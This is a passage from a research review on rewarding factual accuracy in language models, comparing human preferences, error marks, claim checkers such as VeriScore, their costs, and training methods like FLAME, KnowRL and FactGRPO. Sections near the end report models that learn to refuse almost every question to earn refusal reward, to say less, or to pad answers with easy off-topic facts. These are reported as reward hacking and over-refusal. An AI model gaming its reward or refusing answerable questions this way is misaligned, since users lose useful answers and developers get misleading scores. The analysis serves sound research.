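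GPT-4 also had the higher combined score in every field. But that score includes the experts' preference, so it can't be independent evidence that they preferred the answers with fewer errors. Sachdeva and colleagues think the experts preferred GPT-4's answers partly because they were persuasively written. GPT-4 also invented web links, but the experts evidently still preferred its answers.

Field averages can't show which errors matter to a judge. To find out, a researcher would have to count the difference in each type of error between the two answers in every pair, then test which differences predict the judge's choice. The experts' marks make this analysis possible, though agreement on the preferences was low.

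Preferences can carry little information about factuality even when the judge makes no factual mistakes. Suppose the two answers differ in accuracy in only 20% of pairs, and the judge always picks the more accurate one. In the other 80%, the choice depends on completeness, style and other qualities, so a reward model trained on all the pairs would learn mostly about those qualities.

An error mark has the opposite limitation, because it can record a real mistake that barely affects the answer. One human-written answer explained that nuclear weapons are hard to build because they need a lot of a very rare isotope of uranium. It also called uranium itself fairly rare, which an expert marked as false. Correcting that mistake doesn't change the answer's main point, so a judge could sensibly prefer it to a vaguer answer with no marked errors.

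### An audit of an automatic checker

Splitting an answer into claims should reduce the influence of tone, but the verifier can still be wrong, as Amatya and colleagues showed in their audit of VeriScore.

The researchers drew 300 claims from answers by six versions of Llama 3.1 8B, five trained for factuality with different methods and one without that training. Two of the researchers labelled each claim without seeing VeriScore's verdict. They had the question, the sentence the claim came from and up to ten web search results, and could call a claim supported only if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it. The analysis, like VeriScore, counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was inconclusive.

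Both researchers thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Among the 203 claims on which they gave the same support label, VeriScore agreed with them 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The 84% slightly overstates agreement because it leaves out the claims on which the researchers disagreed. VeriScore matched one researcher 80% of the time and the other 75%, while the researchers matched each other 78% of the time. So on this task, VeriScore agreed with a researcher about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other.

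VeriScore was more reliable when it accepted a claim as supported by the evidence than when it rejected one. On the claims where the researchers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of the claims it rejected did have support.

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims and VeriScore accepts 20. Its precision is 20/30, or 0.67. If the audit's rates apply, about 19.4 of the accepted claims and 3.5 of the rejected ones have support. The corrected precision is 22.9/30, or 0.76. For a measured precision of *p*, the correction is:

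corrected precision = 0.97p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.35 + 0.62p

A measured 0.90 becomes 0.91, so the scores of very accurate answers need almost no correction. A measured 0.35, the untrained Llama model's score on biographies, becomes 0.57, so the model may have got more than half of its claims right rather than about a third.

The correction is rough because the audit used equal numbers of claims from each combination of supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant, while real answers have a different mix. The researchers also judged whether the search results supported a claim, not whether it was true.

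For training, the ranking of answers matters more than their absolute scores. The formula always rises with *p*, so correcting every score in the same way would not change the ranking. A measured lead of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.06, which random mistakes could reverse more easily, but the verifier would still score the better answer higher on average.

The mistakes become a bias if they fall more heavily on one kind of answer. Suppose two answers, one about a famous scientist and one about an obscure one, each make 24 true claims and 6 false ones. The verifier rejects all the false claims, but it also wrongly rejects 2 true claims about the famous scientist and 8 about the obscure one. The answers then score 0.73 and 0.53, although they are equally accurate. Such a bias is plausible because VeriScore has trouble with poorly documented facts, but the audit didn't compare famous and obscure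 subjects.

The audit also covered the language model that Amatya and colleagues used to filter out irrelevant claims. The researchers confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Almost half of the removed claims were therefore relevant, so the 4 to 15 point drop in precision after filtering overstates how much filler the answers contained.

### Scores that change while the answers stay the same

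A claim checker's results can also vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some of the lists contained song titles with no statement attached, and in one, "a community leader" and "an community leader" counted as two supported claims about the same woman.

This adds noise to comparisons between models. In a separate test with an older checker, they scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and the F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference (−2.1 to 5.0 points) included the 2.7-point improvement they had first measured for *FactAlign*'s released model. They then scored that model and its starting point together, on 190 prompts with the same search set-up, and confirmed a gain of about the same size.

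This kind of noise also matters in training. *FLAME* and Mask-DPO pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which favours answers the checker got wrong, since an answer can rank highest because of an undeserved high score. Scoring each answer twice and averaging would help, but it would double the amount of scoring.

Changing the evidence has effects that repeating the check can't average out. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia, the verdict stayed the same for only 73% to 76% of claims from the models that wrote long biographies. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so most of the differences were claims that Wikipedia didn't cover. For the same answers, two of the trained models scored just below the untrained one with web search and above it with Wikipedia, so a developer choosing between them would have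 reached a different conclusion depending on the evidence used.

The verifier's mistakes also depended on the evidence. With Wikipedia passages, the researchers confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. Wrong acceptances, which were rare with web search, were about as common as wrong rejections.

The remaining choices concern how developers turn labels into a score, and they can matter just as much:

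- Amatya and colleagues raised K, the target number of supported claims, from 5 to 29, and the untrained model's F1@K on biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33.
- One trained model usually answered in a single word. Its precision on general factual questions was 0.10 when answers without claims counted as zero, and 0.78 when the researchers left those answers out.
- Scoring the same model on a version of the LongFact prompts regenerated in 2026 moved its scores by about 19 points.

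Fixing K and the set of prompts would prevent the first and last of these problems within a single project. Scores from different projects still wouldn't be comparable, and a developer would still need to work out which K is right.

### Whole-answer reward models on long texts

The alternative to a claim checker is often a reward model that reads the entire answer. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 of these in *Long-form RewardBench*. Some were classifiers, which return a number directly, and others were general language models that wrote out a verdict. On most tasks, the model had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but for mathematical reasoning it chose between two.

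The best model, a classifier with three billion parameters, was right 74.9% of the time overall. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, were within one percentage point of it. On open-ended questions, most of the leading models scored between 50% and 61%, although two classifiers from the same developer reached 86% and 88%.

These figures don't measure factual accuracy. Outside the reasoning tasks, language models chose which answers counted as correct. GPT-4o scored each response against its own list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winner. When Huang and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to pick the best answer directly, it matched the benchmark's choice on only 46.5% of the open-ended questions. Either the way of asking makes a large difference, or many of the answers were too close to rank reliably. The winning answers to those questions were also longer, averaging 1,463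 tokens against 1,013 for the losing ones, so a reward model could have improved its results just by rating longer answers higher.

A second test is more relevant to factuality. The researchers inserted a factual or safety-related error at different places in responses of different lengths, and measured whether each reward model detected it. Detection rates varied with the position of the error. Response length also mattered considerably for the models that wrote verdicts, while the classifiers did better on longer responses than those models did.

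The reward model tends to miss errors in some parts of an answer more than others. This is a bias, because a false date is equally false wherever it appears, and training on such scores would remove fewer errors from those parts. VeriScore should have less trouble with position, because it works through an answer sentence by sentence and checks each claim separately.

Huang and colleagues also found that language models did worse when they scored answers one at a time than when they picked the best from a group, because they often gave different answers the same score. Such ties are a problem for online training methods such as GRPO, which learn from the differences between scores. A claim count can produce ties too, but it usually separates long answers more finely than a rating from 1 to 10.

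Claim checks with good evidence therefore look like the cleanest available signal for factuality alone. The measured gap in agreement is small, and their advantage comes more from making mistakes that are easier to measure and correct. A developer can estimate how often a verifier wrongly rejects a claim by auditing a few hundred claims, as Amatya and colleagues did, and can improve the search if it misses too much evidence. Correcting for the effect of assertiveness on crowdworkers' marks would require a second set of labels from people who had checked the facts.

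## What each kind of feedback costs

Marking errors gives a developer more information than choosing between whole answers, and two studies found that it takes almost the same amount of time. The annotators in both studies already had the evidence in front of them, however. Checking claims is much slower when people have to search web pages for the evidence, and most developers leave that work to programs.

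### Marking takes about as long as choosing

Wu and colleagues found that their two tasks, which produced different kinds of feedback, each took a worker about six minutes per question. They paid about $1.65 per question for either task, with a base rate of $1.50 and another $0.30 if the worker had three or more passages to read.

| | Marking errors | Choosing between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 1 | 4 |
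| Work | Mark irrelevant text and factual errors, find missing information in the passages, rewrite the answer | Compare all six pairs |
| Training data from about 2,850 questions | 5,011 sentences labelled for factual error, 15,438 sub-sentences labelled for relevance, 6,821 pairs for completeness | 14,981 pairs, not counting ties |

Marking one answer therefore took about as long as judging six pairs. But the six pairs came from only four answers, so they overlap. A worker who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C as well, so these six pairs contain less information than six pairs made from twelve different answers.

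Both tasks were much quicker than writing a good answer, which took about 15 minutes per question in the project that supplied the questions. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on human-written answers to every training question. That model made more factual errors than the one trained with error marks, although its data cost more to produce.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang and colleagues timed both kinds of feedback on pairs of answers. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer. They took 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked spans and gave reasons for both answers. According to the researchers, annotators already have to read closely and form reasons in order to choose, so writing those reasons down adds little time.

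The extra 36 seconds seem too short for the marking itself, since annotators highlighted about ten spans per pair of answers and ticked nearly four reasons for each span, or about 40 ticks in all. Marking must have saved time elsewhere, probably because annotators can choose between two answers faster once they have noted the faults in both.

A choice gives one training pair, while the full procedure gives an average of 10.4, made up of the choice itself and one edited pair for each disliked span in either answer. The full procedure therefore takes 44 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a choice alone. But CH-Wang and colleagues warn against just counting pairs, because some kinds may be more useful for training than others. Their results support this, since using far fewer step-by-step pairs barely lowered the model's rating.

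The extra 36 seconds are better judged by how much they improved the trained model. CH-Wang and colleagues cite the small lead of the model trained on step-by-step edits over the one trained on full rewrites, but both learned from rewrites that needed the marks. The step-by-step model's lead over the model trained on choices alone was much larger, so the marks helped considerably more than the researchers claim, at least in overall quality.

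They also suggest cheaper procedures that they haven't tested. Annotators could mark only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about, or skip giving reasons and let the rewriting model guess what was wrong. They could also read one answer instead of two, which could save nearly half the cost if reading takes up most of the time, but they might read less carefully if they don't have to choose between answers.

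### When people have to check against outside sources

All of these times depend on the passages and documents the researchers supplied. CH-Wang and colleagues also told their annotators to skim the source document only briefly, so 455 seconds is not how long it takes to check two long answers for factual errors.

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4, which pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work at those rates. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the model that wrote them, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents and took roughly 14 to 37 seconds. The work is quick because the claims in a biography all concern one person, so an annotator can check many of them on the same page, and because a language model had already done a first split of the text into claims.

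In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report much higher costs for checking claims on varied subjects. They collected language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and hired three professional annotators to check every claim. Each annotator read the question and the answer, then went through up to ten web pages until they could reach a verdict. The annotators also recorded the passage that settled the verdict and how important the claim was to the question.

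Each annotator took about three minutes and cost $2.50 per claim. With three annotators, a claim cost $7.50, and the whole job took 294 hours. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, so checking one answer cost about $28 with one annotator and $85 with three. Min and colleagues paid $4 for an answer with two to four times as many claims.

Pay explains part of the gap. Niwa and colleagues' costs come to about $50 an hour, which probably includes the annotation company's fee. But each claim also took at least five times as long to check as a claim in a biography. That was with a program finding the web pages beforehand, and with PDFs left out because long documents would take too long to read. Annotators who had to search for evidence themselves would presumably need more than three minutes per claim.

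Many of the verdicts were also inconclusive. The evidence supported or refuted 62% of the 1,913 claims in the final dataset and didn't settle another 29%. The remaining 9% were statements, such as value judgements, that no evidence could settle. The total cost was $14,632, or about $12.40 per claim with a definite verdict.

### What an automatic check costs

Programs are far cheaper, but they can be slow. The original version of VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues rebuilt it to take less than five seconds on average. Checking 100,000 training answers one after another would take about 139 days with the original and about 6 days with the faster version.

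The faster version of VeriScore makes the same kinds of calls but runs many of them at the same time. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and 20 claims. VeriScore needs ten extraction calls, 20 searches and 20 verdicts, or 50 calls in all. The original version made them mostly one after another. The new version sends all ten sentences to the model together, then runs the 20 searches together, then requests the 20 verdicts together. It still needs three rounds, because it can't search for a claim before extracting it or judge the claim before seeing the search results.

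Speed matters most in online training. In offline training, a developer could run many copies of the slow version in parallel and wait. Either way, the developer pays for the calls. Chen and colleagues' version uses a pool of workers serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and searches Google through a paid service.

Two recent papers give prices for model calls. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), which covers medical answers, reports $149.82 for 27,751 verification requests, or about half a cent per claim. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of model-written claims, reports about $50 for 13,000 labelling requests.

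At half a cent per claim, verdicts on 2 million claims (100,000 answers with 20 claims each) would cost about $10,000. The same claims would cost at least $200,000 at Min and colleagues' rates and $5 million with one of Niwa and colleagues' annotators. But the $10,000 doesn't include extracting the claims or searching for evidence. Each cent per search would add $20,000, so the searches could easily cost more than the verdicts. A developer can avoid paying per search by keeping a private collection of documents, but searching it takes computing time. In the medical study, finding passages for the 27,751 claims took between 5 and 27 hours, depending on the retrieval program.

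More thorough checking costs even more. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with web search checked articles that language models had written to mislead. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them.

Filtering can also increase the number of checks needed for each preference pair. To build pairs for DPO, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions and ran VeriScore on every answer. They kept a pair only if the two answers differed enough in precision and were similar in length, so about 40,000 checks produced 3,700 pairs, or nearly 11 checks per pair.

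With a reward model trained on human labels, the developer pays for the labels only once. Wu and colleagues paid about $4,700 for the error marks they used in training, at $1.65 a question. The resulting reward models then scored 80,000 answers during a training run that took about 15 hours in total on two GPUs. Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to the training time.

Using a verifier costs money for every new answer. At half a cent per claim and 20 claims per answer, the verdicts alone would cost more than $4,700 after about 47,000 answers, and a developer who repeated the run with different settings would pay again. But by the earlier estimate, the reward models missed more than a quarter of false sentences, and people would have to label new answers once the policy's writing had changed enough.

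Auditing a verifier also requires human labels. Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore needed two people's judgements on 300 claims. At three minutes and $2.50 per judgement, that would take 30 hours and cost $1,500, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run. An audit of specialist material needs people who know the field. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) used two annotators with relevant expertise to check the claims in each scientific field. At three minutes per judgement, the maximum sample of 1,000 claims would take two annotators 100 hours in total. These annotators were volunteers, but a developer would normally have to pay them. A developer would also need a new audit after changing the subject matter, the evidence source or the model behind the verifier, since any of these can change the mistakes the verifier makes.

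### The price of a usable label

For training on factuality, the price of a judgement matters less than the price of a usable label:

cost per usable label = cost per judgement / share of judgements that are usable

The table gives the cost per judgement, worked out from the figures above.

| Judgement | Study | Cost | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers overall | Wu and colleagues | $0.31 | Facts decide an unknown share of choices |
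| Sentence has a factual error or not | Wu and colleagues | $0.94 | Price also covers relevance, completeness and a rewrite |
| Claim checked against Wikipedia | Min and colleagues | $0.10–0.15 | Biographies only |
| Claim checked against web pages | Niwa and colleagues | $2.50 | One annotator; many claims stay unsettled |
| Claim checked by a model | *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* | $0.005 | Excludes extraction, retrieval and audits |

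A preference costs a third as much as a sentence label, so preferences are the cheaper source of judgements about factuality only if factual accuracy decided more than a third of the workers' choices. Wu and colleagues didn't record the reasons for those choices, so we can't tell whether it did. The comparison also counts the whole $1.65 as the cost of the factuality labels, which would be much cheaper for a developer who wanted the relevance labels and the rewrites anyway.

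Labels also have to be right, and paying for expertise doesn't guarantee that. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers recruited PhD-level experts to check claims in long research reports written by AI systems. The experts worked within their own specialities, chose the reports they were most confident about, and had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. Working alone, they were right on only 60.8% of claims with trusted labels. Taking a majority vote of three such experts would triple the cost but raise accuracy to just 66%, even if there were only two possible verdicts and the experts made independent mistakes. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so experts would probably do better on ordinary ones.

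Automatic labels can therefore be better value than careful human labels even if they contain more mistakes, as long as an audit shows what those mistakes are. For open-ended questions, automatic labels are so much cheaper that a developer could spend thousands of dollars on audits and still save money.

None of these studies measured how long the same people take, with evidence supplied, to choose between answers on factual accuracy alone and to mark only factual errors. Marking errors might take nearly as long as checking every claim if annotators had to find their own evidence, but no study timed this. Nor did any study compare the factual precision of models trained with each method on the same budget. CH-Wang and colleagues came closest by measuring both annotation time and the quality of the trained model, but their judges rated answers overall rather than on factual precision alone.

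## What models learn to do under each reward

A policy learns whatever raises its reward, which may not be accuracy. Precision can rise simply because a model says less, so it helps to count the correct and incorrect claims in its answers separately.

### Preferences and longer answers

*FLAME* measured how ordinary preference training affects factual accuracy. The study fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers. The fine-tuned model scored its own answers to further requests on how well they followed the instructions, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The preferences came from the model rather than from people, but they still applied to whole answers.

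The table gives results for biographies and for Alpaca Fact, a set of 241 fact-seeking requests. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained with ordinary DPO, across 805 requests of all kinds. Claim counts are averages per answer.

| Llama 2 70B | Win rate | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Precision | Alpaca Fact: correct / incorrect claims | Precision |
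|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 16.7 / 29.0 | 38.6% |
| Then ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 22.9 / 34.6 | 41.6% |
| Then DPO on factuality alone | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 17.5 / 19.0 | 48.2% |
| Full FLAME method | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 24.1 / 25.5 | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 66.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 | 33.2% | 22.3 / 36.4 | 39.3% |

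Ordinary DPO made biographies 22% longer and answers to Alpaca Fact 64% longer. Incorrect claims rose on both, but precision fell only on biographies, because the claims added there were less accurate than the existing ones. DPO added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 incorrect ones to biographies, so about 30% of the net addition was correct, compared with 44% of claims before DPO. On Alpaca Fact, about 53% of the net addition was correct, compared with 37% before. Longer answers lower precision when the model fills the space with facts it has learned less well, as it probably does when asked about obscure people.

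Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own preference-trained version, had the highest win rate and the most incorrect claims, though its training differed in many other ways. None of these results measure tone. But Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive answers, which suggests that human preferences would also reward confidence.

Amatya and colleagues repeated the 70B experiment in 2026 and found the same effect. Ordinary DPO lowered precision on all three sets of factual requests, from 53.9% to 51.6% on biographies, from 44.3% to 43.7% on Alpaca Fact, and from 54.7% to 51.5% on the third set. The drops are modest and come from a single training run.

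Fine-tuning on human answers seems to have hurt factuality more than training on preferences did. The 70B model's biographies had a precision of 53.1% before fine-tuning, when it was shown five examples, and 44.7% afterwards. *FLAME* attributes the drop to human answers containing facts the model doesn't know, which teaches it to state things whether or not it knows them.

A smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B supports this. Giving the model retrieved documents raised the precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then trained the model, without documents, to prefer those biographies to its own unaided ones. Precision dropped to 23.5%, and incorrect claims rose to 34.9 per biography. When they instead trained it on pairs of its own unaided biographies ranked by FActScore, precision rose to 41.6%. Gu and colleagues saw a similar drop when only the preferred answers came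 from a model with a reference document.

The full FLAME method builds on this finding. A classifier first picks out requests that need facts. For those, fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses two sets of pairs, one ranked by instruction-following and one by factual precision. FLAME discards a factuality pair if its two answers differ by more than half a point on the five-point instruction-following scale, so that the two sets conflict less.

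The FLAME model made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than the model trained with ordinary DPO on both tests, and it did not lose to that model in the judge's comparisons. DPO on factuality alone reached about the same precision, but its answers were somewhat less detailed and won only 40.8% of comparisons. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Both gave plenty of detail about a better-known actor.

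When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, it beat ordinary DPO by 2.6 points on biographies and won 37.7% of the judge's comparisons, whereas the published figures were 5.6 points and 51.2%. It still avoided most of the loss in accuracy, but it reduced helpfulness, an effect the original paper hadn't found. The team had to replace the unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, and either change could explain part of the difference.

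### When saying less pays

Rewarding factual precision encourages a model to say less, because it can raise its precision by dropping the claims it is least sure of. If the reward also scores refusals generously, the model may do best by not answering at all.

KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, trains on short questions. Its reward for the answer itself is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Refusing therefore gets a higher average reward whenever *p* is below two thirds, which is most of the time on hard questions.

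In four of the five training runs, the model refused at least 97% of questions towards the end. The fifth run combined a supervised warm-up with a learning rate one tenth of that in the released code, and its model refused only 0.2%. All five runs had the same incentive to refuse, so a developer can't predict from the reward formula alone whether a model will end up refusing almost every question.

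The released KnowRL model had also become very cautious. On 500 short factual questions, its refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure counts only the questions it answered.

Wang and colleagues tested the all-or-nothing reward, which is given only if every claim has support, on long answers. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and MiMo 7B, and tested each on 100 biographies and 100 LongFact prompts. The counts below are each model's average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct. They are for the version in which the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning.

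| Model and test | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 89.9% → 97.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 28.7% → 75.7% |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 84.7% → 91.2% |
| MiMo 7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 19.1% → 27.2% |

On LongFact, Qwen's answers lost six correct claims and about two incorrect ones. That might suit someone reading about a medicine, but most readers would probably be worse off. On biographies, where most of Qwen's claims had been wrong, its answers lost ten incorrect claims and gained one correct claim. MiMo's biographies also lost far more incorrect claims than correct ones. The same reward can therefore make answers more or less useful, depending on how accurate the model was to begin with.

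Qwen also learned to refuse about 30% of the biographies, and MiMo about 20%. The share of Qwen's biographies with no errors rose from 5% to 44%, but the researchers counted an answer without claims, such as a refusal, as error-free. If 30 of the 100 were refusals, about 14 of the remaining 70 had no errors, or 20%. That is still an improvement on 5%, but a much smaller one than the rise to 44% suggests.

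The long-answer reward may not be the main cause of those refusals. Training also included short questions, for which a refusal earned 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, and the researchers think the model's tendency to refuse carried over from these. This tendency also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when necessary. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model didn't recognise any of the unanswerable questions.

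Wang and colleagues regarded the loss of detail as reward hacking and tried two more ways to prevent it, besides their penalty for thin answers. The first gave a bonus when a language model rated the new answer as more informative than the untrained model's. This added few claims, perhaps because the judge still chose shorter, more accurate answers despite being told to ignore accuracy. The second rewarded a higher ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the untrained model's. Answers became longer, but they had the lowest accuracy of any version on all three long-answer benchmarks.

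They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This did slightly better on claim-level accuracy, but the difference was so small that they put it in an appendix. The strictness of the scoring rule may matter less than it seems.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a more lenient all-or-nothing reward. A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. A true claim that the documents don't mention therefore need not lower the reward. The method also relies on a penalty for drifting from the starting model to preserve correct answers. Wang and colleagues removed that penalty, which left their models freer to give shorter answers.

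### True claims that nobody asked for

If a reward counts supported claims without checking relevance, the safest way for a model to raise it is to add facts that are easy to get right. Amatya and colleagues show this with the online method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. In the configuration that the method's developers released, the reward is S/(1 + T), plus at most 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer.

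Adding one claim with a chance *p* of being supported raises the first term, on average, if:

(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1)

The threshold is the answer's current score, much as it is under plain precision. An answer with no claims scores 0, so any claim with some chance of being supported improves it. As the score rises, the model needs claims that are more likely to be supported, and these are easiest to find in general knowledge.

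One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality, but it would have scored 0 if the model had stopped after admitting it didn't know. Another prompt asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, and the model switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. These answers come from a run without the relevance term, but a term worth at most 0.1 would hardly have changed the incentive. Adding it in a second run made no measurable difference.

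FactGRPO's reward clearly gives credit for filler claims, but this short training run provides little evidence that the model had learned to exploit that. Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describe this as reward hacking. That is hard to accept because 36% was at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers, which went up to 46%. By their counts, the untrained model averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography and FactGRPO averaged 1.1. On Alpaca Fact, however, filler rose slightly, from 20% of supported claims to 25%.

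Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, but it also lowered the untrained model's precision, by about 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca Fact. The drop is mostly due to a flaw in how VeriScore measures answers. This flaw would affect a comparison of trained models only if one of them produced much more filler than the others.

### Five methods on the same test

Amatya and colleagues first tested each method in a set-up as close as possible to the original, and none reproduced in full. FLAME kept part of its gain in factuality but lost helpfulness, and KnowRL's higher accuracy came from refusing to answer. The other three methods also had mixed results.

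- FactAlign's released model still made about 46 claims per answer, with 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than its starting point. This is a real gain in accuracy, with no sign of the model saying less. A version that the researchers trained themselves lost 2.6 points of F1@100. But they left out the general conversation data, and Huang and Chen's own version without that data hadn't improved either.
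- FactGRPO's precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, while its number of supported claims fell by about a tenth. The original paper reports large gains in precision together with more detail.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a short question, writes that estimate into the prompt, and uses PPO with a reward that depends on it. The PPO stage added 0.33 points of precision on average, against a published 1.20 for the same stages. The model almost never refused, even though the estimator classed between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown.

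The researchers then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B using low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and add a small set of trainable ones. They tested the models on two sets of short questions and two of long answers. The table gives the results for biographies. The last two columns exclude claims that a language model labeled irrelevant.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
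|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers are very short. Its supervised stage trains on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and PPO left the length unchanged. The gain in precision after filtering is statistically significant, but answers this short are not useful as biographies, and F1@20 falls almost to zero.

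The other significant gain is FactGRPO's 0.017 on F1@20 after filtering, which comes from better precision on fewer claims. This gain depends on the choice of K. The researchers had set K to the median number of claims in an earlier group of models. Adding their final FactGRPO run to that group would have raised K from 20 to 23, and at 23 the gain is no longer significant. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost 25, while FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two points of the untrained model.

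Most of these changes happened before the reward had any effect. Four of the five methods begin with a supervised stage on the new model, and Amatya and colleagues tested the models after that stage alone. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from the untrained model's 41.6% to 23.6% after the supervised stage, then to 23.1% after reward training. On long answers, the second stage changed precision and F1@K by less than three points for every method, and none of the changes was significant. The supervised data had already fixed the format and length of the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about which reward is best.

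This result is also limited as evidence against the original claims. The researchers tested one model with eight billion parameters and trained it once per method, using adapters instead of full fine-tuning. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and the researchers predicted beforehand that its gain would fall far short of the original. KnowRL and FAITH were built for short questions, though FAITH's developers present it as a general method.

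The common test put FLAME at a less obvious disadvantage. The supervised data came from the earlier reproduction, so Llama 3.1 8B trained on answers by Llama 2 70B instead of its own. This is close to the mistake FLAME was designed to avoid.

A developer should therefore not expect any of these methods to work well straight from the published code on a small budget. This reproduction can't show whether they work with the full budget, though FactAlign's released model suggests that at least one of them does.

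### Leaving out what the model does not know

A model rewarded for precision learns to write briefly about everything unless it can tell which of its claims are doubtful. Two methods from 2026 directly train models to recognize doubtful claims.

In Liu and Wang's system, from April, the model lists the claims it might make and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops claims below 0.8, writes the answer from the rest, and prints each claim's confidence beside it. A reader who wants more detail can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

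The model has to be trained to give meaningful confidences. After teaching it the format, Liu and Wang build DPO pairs in which both versions contain the same claims, but the preferred one has corrected confidences, higher for supported claims and lower for unsupported ones. They apply the reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every claim only after this step, and only to the words of the claims, so that it can't alter the confidences.

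One experiment used GRPO to train accuracy and confidence together, adding a reward term for how well each confidence score matched the facts. About 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct. GRPO compares whole answers, and two answers to the same question usually contain different claims. The difference in reward depends mostly on which answer has more correct claims, so the model gets little guidance about confidence. As the model improves, most of its claims are correct, so it loses little reward by giving high confidence to all of them.

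With the separate stages, the precision of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. Liu and Wang describe the biography result as a 39.9% relative improvement over the continuous reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which reached 47.1%. But they copied that figure from the earlier paper, where the same model scored 25.9% before training. Each method gained about 20 points over its own starting point, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer Liu and Wang's method.

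Most of the gain also came from the confidence training. On biographies, it raised precision from 49.2% to 64.7%, and the factuality reward then raised it to 65.9%. The pairs used in the confidence training don't favour one set of claims over another, so precision probably rose mostly because the filter had better confidences and dropped more false claims.

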